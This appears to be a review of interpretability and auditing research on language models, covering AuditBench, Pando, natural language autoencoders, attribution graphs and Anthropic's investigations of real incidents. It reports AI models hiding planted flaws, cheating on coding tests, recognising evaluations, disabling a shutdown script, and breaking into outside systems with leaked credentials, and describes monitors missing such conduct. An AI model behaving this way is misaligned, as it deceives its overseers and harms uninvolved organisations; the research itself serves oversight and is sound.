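The three best tools are all black-box methods. Text completion gives the model plain text without chat formatting and lets it continue. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, which can expose what it saw in training. For example, models trained to praise Anthropic's researchers wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, whereas none of the white-box tools helped.

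The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAE features, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations, and with the harsher concealment training they lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

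Only the SAE counts as a mechanistic tool here, and no entry used circuit analysis. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because it showed the features active on 50 fixed, generic prompts. A flaw that appears only in conversations about AI regulation may barely show up on those prompts. With the best black-box tools, a second language model wrote up to 100 new prompts at a time, guided by a hint from the agent. Without these prompts, the same tools did no better than chat. Part of their lead therefore comes from trying more varied inputs, which might also help a white-box tool.

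SAEs did help in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the flaw in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 attempts, and two of the black-box tools in 15.

### How training changes the result

How a flaw was planted and hidden mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest type of model, where the flaw was planted with documents and concealed more mildly, and on 22.2% with the hardest, where it was planted with demonstrations and concealed with KTO. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

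Text completion leads mainly because of its results on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded over 80% of the time. This makes sense because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4's flaw may well write another one when given plain text. The tool would work less well on a flaw that no document describes.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3 14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. AuditBench's main results use the Llama models, all of which showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained model. Even so, an auditor can fail because the planted behaviour is weak rather than because the tool is bad.

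### Evidence that the agent does not use

Some tools revealed useful evidence but didn't help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that the agent didn't always use the tools, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without generated prompts, it never tried it. Another was that models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

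The agent also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. It also misread black-box evidence. Summaries of test conversations described another model's growing enthusiasm quite directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

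A low score in AuditBench can reflect a weak agent as much as a weak tool, and a more capable agent might get more out of a sparse autoencoder. But evidence that is hard to interpret is a real disadvantage for an auditor choosing a tool today.

The scoring also has no penalty for false alarms, even when nine guesses out of ten are wrong. A blind game that Anthropic ran in January 2026 did include harmless models, two of them alongside three trained to sabotage work. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all five correctly. The sabotage models had not been trained to avoid detection, so this was a basic test.

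*Introspection Adapters* (2026) has since achieved the best score on AuditBench with a different approach, training a small add-on that makes a model report behaviours it has learned. With the add-on, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method. These baselines differ from the ones in the table above, so the 59% and the 58.0% are not directly comparable.

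### Pando: when the model's explanation is wrong

A contest can't show what white-box access adds if the right prompt exposes a model's flaw, because a researcher who finds the flaw with an SAE might have found it just as easily by prompting. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this problem by controlling the model's statements about itself and how many of its answers the auditor sees.

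They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Every case has ten fields, but the rule uses only one to four of them. In one of the three scenarios, the model decides whether a request violates policy. For illustration, suppose that its rule has a path on which it answers "yes" if

oversight = low, logging = off and risk > 70

One input has low oversight, logging off and a risk of 90, so the answer is yes. It also has an unauthorised user, a trust score of 22 and a complexity of 85, which don't affect the answer. A model in the faithful group learns to give the three real reasons. A model in the misleading group learns to say it answered yes because the user was unauthorised, the complexity was above 80 and the trust score was below 50. A third group is not trained to explain its answers.

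Changing the input can distinguish the two explanations. If the trust score rises from 22 to 80 and nothing else changes, the misleading explanation no longer supports a yes, but the model still answers yes. The auditor can't run this test because it sees only ten randomly chosen cases with the model's answers. If low and high oversight are equally common, logging is on half the time, and risk is spread evenly from 0 to 100, only about 7% of cases follow the path above. Ten random cases would include none of these about 46% of the time.

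A language model, GPT-5.1, then writes a rule based on the ten cases and the output of one tool. A second model applies this rule to the other 90 cases, and the score is how often its answers match the trained model's.

| Added to the ten cases | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
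| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |

Asking the model works best when its explanations are faithful. When they are absent or misleading, the two gradient methods score about 3 to 5 points higher than using the ten cases alone, while SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing stay close to that baseline. Each figure has a margin of about 2 points either way.

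The gradient method is ordinary gradient saliency, applied to the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" and summed over the tokens in each field. Relevance patching changes the rules of the backward pass to get more reliable scores. Its inventors presented it as a method for discovering circuits, but Zhong and colleagues used it only to score the ten input fields. Its win therefore counts in favour of input attribution, although the technique came from mechanistic research.

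These methods found the right fields much more reliably than the accuracies suggest. The researchers measured this with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. Without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the ten cases alone. But a rule with four fields has 15 decision points, each of which may have its own threshold. Knowing which fields matter doesn't supply those thresholds, so even relevance patching predicted only 60.8% of answers correctly on four-field rules.

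A program with no access to the model's internals did nearly as well. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten cases and took a majority vote, which gave 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a decision tree, but its results still show that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the ten cases. Better statistics could have produced much of the gain from white-box access.

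### Why most of the tools added little

Zhong and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing a model's representation of its task from its computation of the decision. A model that reads an advertisement for a car will represent the brand whether or not the brand affects its answer. A tool that detects "brand" has found something that the model represents but that is irrelevant to the rule.

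They tested this on 80 of the car-buying models by measuring how much of the variation in each tool's field scores two factors explained: which field was being scored, and whether the rule used it. With the logit lens, the first factor explained 47% of the variation and the second added only 2%. With relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. With SAE features chosen by gradient, each factor explained less than 1%.

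They also proved a bound on what any white-box tool can add. Let D be the cases the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about the answer beyond D, V and X. The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor chooses whichever answer is more likely. The tool can improve the predictor's accuracy only by changing the probability of "yes", and Pinsker's inequality limits the average size of that change.

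If a faithful explanation already determines the answer, I is zero and no tool can help. When I is above zero, the bound allows large gains from little information. It allows a gain of 5 points from only 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), and a gain of 59 points from one full bit, which is more than is possible on a yes-or-no question. So the bound identifies situations where white-box tools are useless, but it doesn't explain why circuit tracing failed when there was something left to learn. It also describes an ideal user, and a real one can do worse with more information, as GPT-5.1 did when it got up to 200,000 tokens of circuit traces alongside faithful models' answers.

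The setup may have been hard on the mechanistic tools in other ways. The SAEs and transcoders had been built for Gemma 2 before further training added the hidden rules. That training changed only attention weights, whereas transcoders approximate MLP layers. On the other hand, the models were small, the fields had names, and the rules were far simpler than a hidden motive. An AI research agent also spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor, including using SAE features and attention weights, but gained only 1 to 2 points over relevance patching.

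### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) deals with the difficulty of interpreting a tool's output by producing ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser V, receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only this description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

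‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The intermediate form is a few paragraphs of English, where an SAE has a list of feature strengths.

The verbaliser would write nonsense if training started from unmodified copies, so both copies first learn from summaries. Another Claude model writes these when asked what a language model might be thinking about at a given point in a text. The reconstructor then learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for smaller reconstruction errors. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. This fraction is 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and rises to 0.6 to 0.8 with the later training.

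Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026) tested NLAs on the model that secretly pleases its reward model. In this version of the game, an AI auditor had no access to the training data, and neither the NLA nor a comparison SAE had been trained on the invented documents. The auditor's success rate was 12% to 15% with an NLA and under 3% with other interpretability tools but no NLA. The SAE yielded features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive behind them. The NLA's text sometimes included the motive, and even the fictional Oxford study.

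This is the clearest win for a white-box method in any of these contests, because the auditor could not just search the training data. But the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA also had two advantages. Its two halves started as copies of the flawed model, as they would in a real audit, so their weights contained knowledge of the invented documents. The researchers also trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer produced text about particular habits but not the motive. Someone auditing an unknown flaw would not have that earlier work to help them choose a layer.

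When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, the search alone worked well and the NLA gave no benefit.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs on a real model, Claude Opus 4.6, before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's text referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

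In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation and a rigged tool that returned 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA text, which took little effort to produce, suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers tested this hypothesis with a mechanistic method, an attribution graph. It showed that features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem and influenced the answer more strongly than the tool's result did.

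NLA text also suggested that the model often recognised tests without saying so. It contained signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, but steering it towards or away from awareness of testing moved the measure in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts did not raise the measure in any of 11 tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure only for comparisons, and say linear probes might detect the same thing.

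### Explanations that an NLA invents

NLA text contains many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, it included the false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle. General themes are right more often than details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. These patterns were found in claims about the input text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

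Accurate reconstruction doesn't solve this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "Portuguese" for activations that represent Russian, and the reconstructor learned this code. The reconstructor would then recover those activations perfectly from false descriptions.

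Something similar can happen in practice. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B was first trained on implausible statements. It reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The readable and mostly sensible text of Anthropic's NLAs must therefore depend a good deal on the summaries they are first trained on. Sutter and colleagues found much the same problem with flexible maps in causal abstraction.

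Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, offer a partial remedy. They train the verbaliser against the whole range of activations that a description could fit, instead of a single reconstruction. This limited the growth of invented claims in three families of models. Another partial remedy is to edit a description, reconstruct an activation from each version and steer the model with the difference. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse", Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme about half the time. This shows that the description had some connection to the output, but not that each statement in it was true.

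Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser "fundamentally a black box, non-mechanistic method". It is white-box in the usual sense because it reads activations, but its own workings are as opaque as those of the model it describes. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which sentence, or whether the verbaliser added something the activation didn't contain. It also describes the model's state at only one layer and one token, not how earlier layers produced that state or how later ones use it. An NLA can therefore report that a model expects to be tested without identifying the steps that lead from this expectation to better behaviour.

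An NLA also takes a lot of compute to run, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. This makes it impractical for whole transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes need far less compute for continuous monitoring.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these contests rely on a planted flaw being a fair substitute for one that arises by accident. There are several reasons to doubt this, and they don't all favour the same kind of tool.

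Planting a flaw may leave unusually clear evidence inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 deliberately altered models and found such evidence. It compared activations before and after fine-tuning, and an AI agent given these comparisons identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to such differences and recovered the secret word from most of the models trained to hide one. AuditBench's tools examined only the finished model, so its results may understate what developers could detect by comparing it with an earlier copy. But a flaw that develops gradually over months of varied training may not leave such a clear difference.

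A planted flaw may also be too simple. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that fine-tuning shapes what a model does but not necessarily what it believes, so a model trained to lie may learn a reflex rather than a strategy. The researchers had hoped such models would solve the problem of testing deception detectors, but came to think they don't. A detector that catches reflexive lying might miss strategic deception, though strategic deception might also have a richer internal representation that white-box tools could find more easily.

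Small choices in training can also affect the results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work by Szablewski and colleagues in which interpretability results depended strongly and unpredictably on how the flawed model was trained. This is consistent with the large differences AuditBench found between types of training, which make any ranking of tools based on a single model with a planted behaviour unreliable.

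Some of AuditBench's target models also had an unintended flaw. They failed to stop at the end of a reply and went on to invent the user's next message. A language model found this by reading 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations. On a targeted test, the worst model did it in 66.3% of its responses. Sheshadri and colleagues traced the problem to faulty KTO data, corrected the data and repeated their experiments. Reading outputs was enough to find this flaw because it was visible in them. Opus 4.6's switches of language were just as visible, but their cause wasn't, and the NLA helped to find it.

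The most direct comparison is *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers ran models on many prompts, had an AI agent pick out unexpected behaviour, and edited the prompts to find what caused it. In one example, Gemma made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. A second agent then read the transcript and one proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, each of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of these tools made its predictions better than reading the transcript alone, with two target models and three families of predictor.

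Most of these behaviours were simple, and a white-box tool has less to add when the transcript is visible. A model that hides its reasoning from a grader might have clearer internal signs of doing so. When Karvonen and colleagues looked at why the tools failed, they found that the outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other, so the agent had to guess at the connection. A circuit is supposed to show this connection, but their trial didn't include one. Pando tested circuit tracing on much simpler decisions, and it didn't help.

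## Case studies and investigations of large models

Researchers have mainly used case studies to trace how a prompt leads to a behaviour in large models. They choose one behaviour, propose an explanation and test it. A case study has no rival team or score, so its value depends on how the researchers checked the explanation and whether a simpler tool would have led them to it.

### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

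In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They used a transcoder with 30 million features to draw attribution graphs for it.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might work out that the state is Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The answer is the same either way. The graph showed a two-step route:

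1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin".

It also showed a shortcut that skips Texas, so the model seems to do both.

The researchers checked this route on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", although nothing in the original prompt referred to California.

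The method guarantees some of this agreement. It holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the graph and the direct effects on features before that layer must match. Effects on later features and on the output can differ from the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to the output.

A simpler method could probably have answered the Dallas question. Texas is easy to guess as the intermediate step, so a researcher could patch activations from the Oakland prompt and look for "Sacramento". The graph was more useful for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". It showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line began, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green",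 the last word changed only if they did so at the line break. Steering alone could have confirmed this, but only if a researcher already suspected that position and those words.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, and couldn't tell whether the model wasn't planning in the others or the transcoder had missed it. Each graph also contains uninterpretable error nodes for what the transcoder got wrong. The researchers group features by hand and simplify the result for readers. The interpretability company Goodfire, which replicated the method on a simple mechanism, reports 59% token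 accuracy for its best transcoder of this kind and calls that consistent with Anthropic's results.

Selected cases can prove that something exists. One well-checked case of a model planning ahead in a poem is enough to refute the claim that language models never do so. But such cases can't show how often models plan, because they come from prompts on which the tools happened to work. This is a bigger problem for an auditor, who doesn't get to choose the prompts. At the same success rate of about one in four, an auditor with twenty suspicious prompts would get about five useful graphs and learn almost nothing from the other fifteen prompts about whether the model is safe.

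### Wrong answers under harmful framing

Attribution graphs copy the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so they can miss the cause of a behavior when it lies in the attention. In preliminary notes from November 2025, researchers at Anthropic investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user announces a harmful purpose. The model correctly answered all 129 two-option questions when they were asked on their own, but only 48.1% after a statement of harmful intent. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model wasn't reliably picking the wrong option.

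The researchers considered three explanations. The harmful context might change which answer the model represents as true, the model might retrieve the right answer and reverse it at the last moment, or something might stop the model from retrieving the right answer.

They tested the first explanation with a feature that marks correct answers. The feature was weaker under harmful framing, but it was still more active on the right option than the wrong one in 93% of cases. They tested the second by examining the attention heads that normally attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. These heads often attended to the wrong option under harmful framing, so the error arose before any late reversal could happen.

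The remaining possibility was interference with the heads themselves. A head's attention score is a product of two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the position it might attend to, so researchers can split the score into contributions from pairs of features. Suppose the pair "an answer is needed" and "this is correct" adds 3 to the right option's score, while the pair "refuse and redirect" and "this is harmful" subtracts 4 from the right option's score and 0.5 from the wrong one's. The totals are then −1 and −0.5, so the head attends more to the wrong option. In a real head, the second pair lowered the score, with a contribution 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the feature for correct answers.

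The researchers then intervened on the model.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| With a statement of harmful intent | 48.1% |
| Same, with the "refuse and redirect" feature suppressed | 93% |
| Same, with "harm detection" amplified on the wrong option | 81% |
| Same, with "harm detection" suppressed on the right option | No consistent recovery |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with a simple explanation. If detecting harm in the right option causes the error, suppressing that detection there should fix it. The model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers. The researchers also found that parts of the activations not captured by their dictionary interact with the refusal feature in ways they couldn't explain.

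A developer who only wanted to restore the model's accuracy might not have needed this analysis. Subtracting a steering vector for refusal might have recovered most of the right answers, but Anthropic's notes don't include that comparison. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) learns such vectors from harmful and harmless instructions, then traces the circuits through which they act. A linear probe could also have shown that the model still represented the correct answer. Neither the vector nor the probe would have shown that the interference happens in the heads that select the answer. That finding gave the researchers somewhere to look next. They found similar interactions, with the same kind of redirection, when users describe medical symptoms or ask for a fake invoice.

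### Evaluation awareness and apparent self-preservation

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the model behaved perfectly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda attributes this to the model being much better than earlier ones at recognising tests. Its good score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Anthropic also declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of extreme scenarios because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to a system card passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog.

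Anthropic subtracted a steering vector from Sonnet 4.5 to stop it from treating the situation as a test. Researchers computed the vector from prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". Nanda says that this worked and made the tests usable again, and that ambitious reverse engineering contributed nothing.

The result is harder to check than the Dallas example, where the expected answer, the capital of California, is well known. Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in a real emergency, so nobody can confirm that the steered model behaved the same way. The vector may also have changed something besides the model's awareness of being tested. A circuit might eventually help separate these effects, but the vector was available when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model.

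Google DeepMind's interpretability team used simple methods to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish its tasks. This behavior, seen in an experiment designed by another group, looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's chain of thought and found signs of confusion about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the model stopped resisting. This black-box experiment tested the explanation directly, since a model trying to preserve itself should have resisted under the clearer instruction too. The result doesn't rule out self-preservation in other situations.

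### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Researchers discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, for instance by praising dictators. Researchers have studied this effect, called emergent misalignment, with both mechanistic and shallower methods.

OpenAI researchers used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. One feature that became more active responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Another group found a direction in a fine-tuned Qwen model by subtracting its mean activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Removing this direction also reduced misbehaviour in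 models fine-tuned on different data.

The simple direction was enough to control the behaviour. The SAE added a description, which suggested that the training had strengthened a character the model could already imitate. This hypothesis is useful because it explains why training on bad code would affect advice about politics. But neither study traced how the bad examples strengthened the feature or direction, or how that led to particular answers. Some of the change may also come from fine-tuning in general, since models trained on secure code also gave misaligned answers, though very rarely. OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples was enough to repair the model.

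### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced a new tool that uses causal effects to produce a simple linear readout. The full paper, by Gurnee and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls it the Jacobian lens. It improves on the logit lens by allowing for what the later layers do. For each layer l, the Jacobian lens calculates how a small change in the activation at position t would change the final activation at that position and later ones, and averages over positions and about a thousand prompts:

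Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t  (t′ ≥ t)

JLens(hₗ) = softmax(LayerNorm(Jₗhₗ) · U)

A small example shows what the matrix corrects. Suppose that an activation has two numbers and that the final layer scores "Texas" by the first one alone. A middle layer stores Texas in the second number, so h = (0, 1), and later layers add the second number to the first. The logit lens looks at the first number too early and gives Texas a score of 0. The derivatives record that the second number will be added to the first, so

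J = (1 1; 0 1),  Jh = (1, 1)

and, leaving out the rescaling, Texas gets a score of 1.

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues found words on these lists that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The list included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to get high scores from a flawed reward model, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code.

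Researchers tested the readout by replacing the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. The model then answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it kept continuing the passage in Spanish. The direction evidently affects answers to questions about the language but not the routine prediction of Spanish words, so an auditor can't assume that everything a model does depends on the directions for the listed words. These directions account for less than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer.

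Anthropic published outside reactions to the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). In one of them, Nanda reproduces the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and explains why the lens works better than the tuned lens, which predicts the model's final output from an earlier activation. The tuned lens picks up whatever the model is likely to work out later, whereas the derivative measures what the model would say, without further reasoning, if a concept were slightly stronger. The derivative also takes little compute, and Nanda found that ten prompts of 128 tokens seemed to be enough.

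Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and puts the Jacobian lens firmly in the first group. In the Dallas example, the lens could reveal "Texas" and let a researcher replace it, which covers much of what the graph showed. It wouldn't show how the Texas features and the capital-naming features combine. He expects the lens to help auditors think of hypotheses but also to produce many false positives, and he wouldn't be surprised if it failed on any particular investigation.

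Nanda also doubts one of the safety results. During tests, the lens sometimes showed words like "fake" and "fictional", and the model behaved worse when Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for those words. Removing them may make the model less aware that it is being tested. It may also just make the model less likely to write words such as "eval" in its reasoning, which affects what it does next. Nanda thinks there is probably a real effect, since the model didn't resort to blackmail even when it hadn't mentioned a test, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

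The lens still misses concepts that need more than one token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In October 2026, Anthropic described a version that fits separate matrices to different clusters of activations and mostly discards the noisy clusters. In Anthropic's tests, this version found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

### Investigations of real incidents

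When a model misbehaves without researchers having planted the behaviour, investigators have no known answer to check their findings against. In its first account, on July 30, 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic at first took these statements largely at face value.

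By August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had described two preliminary findings, motivated reasoning and recklessness, and said that work with resampling and interpretability tools was under way. In September, Anthropic published a full assessment that added a fourth incident and concluded that the first account had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

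The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. To find out whether the model really thought this was a simulation, the investigators read its reasoning, interrupted it with questions, reran it from edited transcripts, and read its activations.

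In a first test, fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from the transcript without its context, and judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original reasoning, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence as real, but rarely did so during the task.

In the reruns, stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan made it more likely to write that the target might be real (about 88% of reruns, up from 11%), but it went ahead in about 45% either way. A line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original upload every time, although in 22% of reruns the model then looked for a simulated way to do it. Near its harmful actions, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the next action,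 but in only 40% if three model turns came in between.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Its reasoning described the company as real, but reruns showed that a different factor mattered.

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which it accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
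| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Like activation patching, these reruns are causal experiments, but researchers change the text instead of the network's activations. They show that signs of missing authorisation changed the model's behaviour, while signs that the situation was real didn't, but they don't explain how a model processes a banner. One weakness is that each rerun begins partway through a transcript, so a model may continue misbehaving because it has already started.

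The white-box evidence was much weaker. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA text included a claim that something was real, but the model's own words did not. Using the template lens, Anthropic found signs of words like "probably" at 11.6% of positions in such passages, compared with 8.2% in a control. Both results suggest unspoken doubt, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own.

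NLA text also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing. This description appeared reliably in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out a possible innocent explanation, that the NLA was describing an argument for continuing that the model was writing. The evidence is better for an internal research model that had also broken into an outside system, because there was a control, though it rests on only ten answers. The description appeared in 10 of 210 answers where this model said it wouldn't attack real targets but carried on, and in none where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

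Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but the July account was wrong because it relied on written reasoning. An automated monitor had much the same problem. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions. Reruns and comparisons with fresh copies did more than either kind of reading to correct the first account. Anthropic doesn't list attribution graphs or any other circuit analysis among its methods, so the investigation can't show whether circuit analysis would have answered the questions the activations left open.

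None of the methods identified a definite cause in training. Anthropic did find that a version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises in respecting limits averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) later described less severe cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or using link shorteners to get around limits on a tool. It groups the cases by what Claude did, which investigators can establish without theorizing about what the model believed.

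### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

Most of the circuit work above depends on a second network that untangles the model's activations, and much of what the graphs leave out is what that network failed to capture. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers may not need this second network. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped Olah study the first circuits in image models. He now thinks that they misread the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are understandable as they are.

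Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first found neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the model to mix unrelated concepts, changing the architecture alone shouldn't have helped this much. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated things.

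Cammarata also reinterprets the original examples. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination. He also says the famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars detected a V shape common to both.

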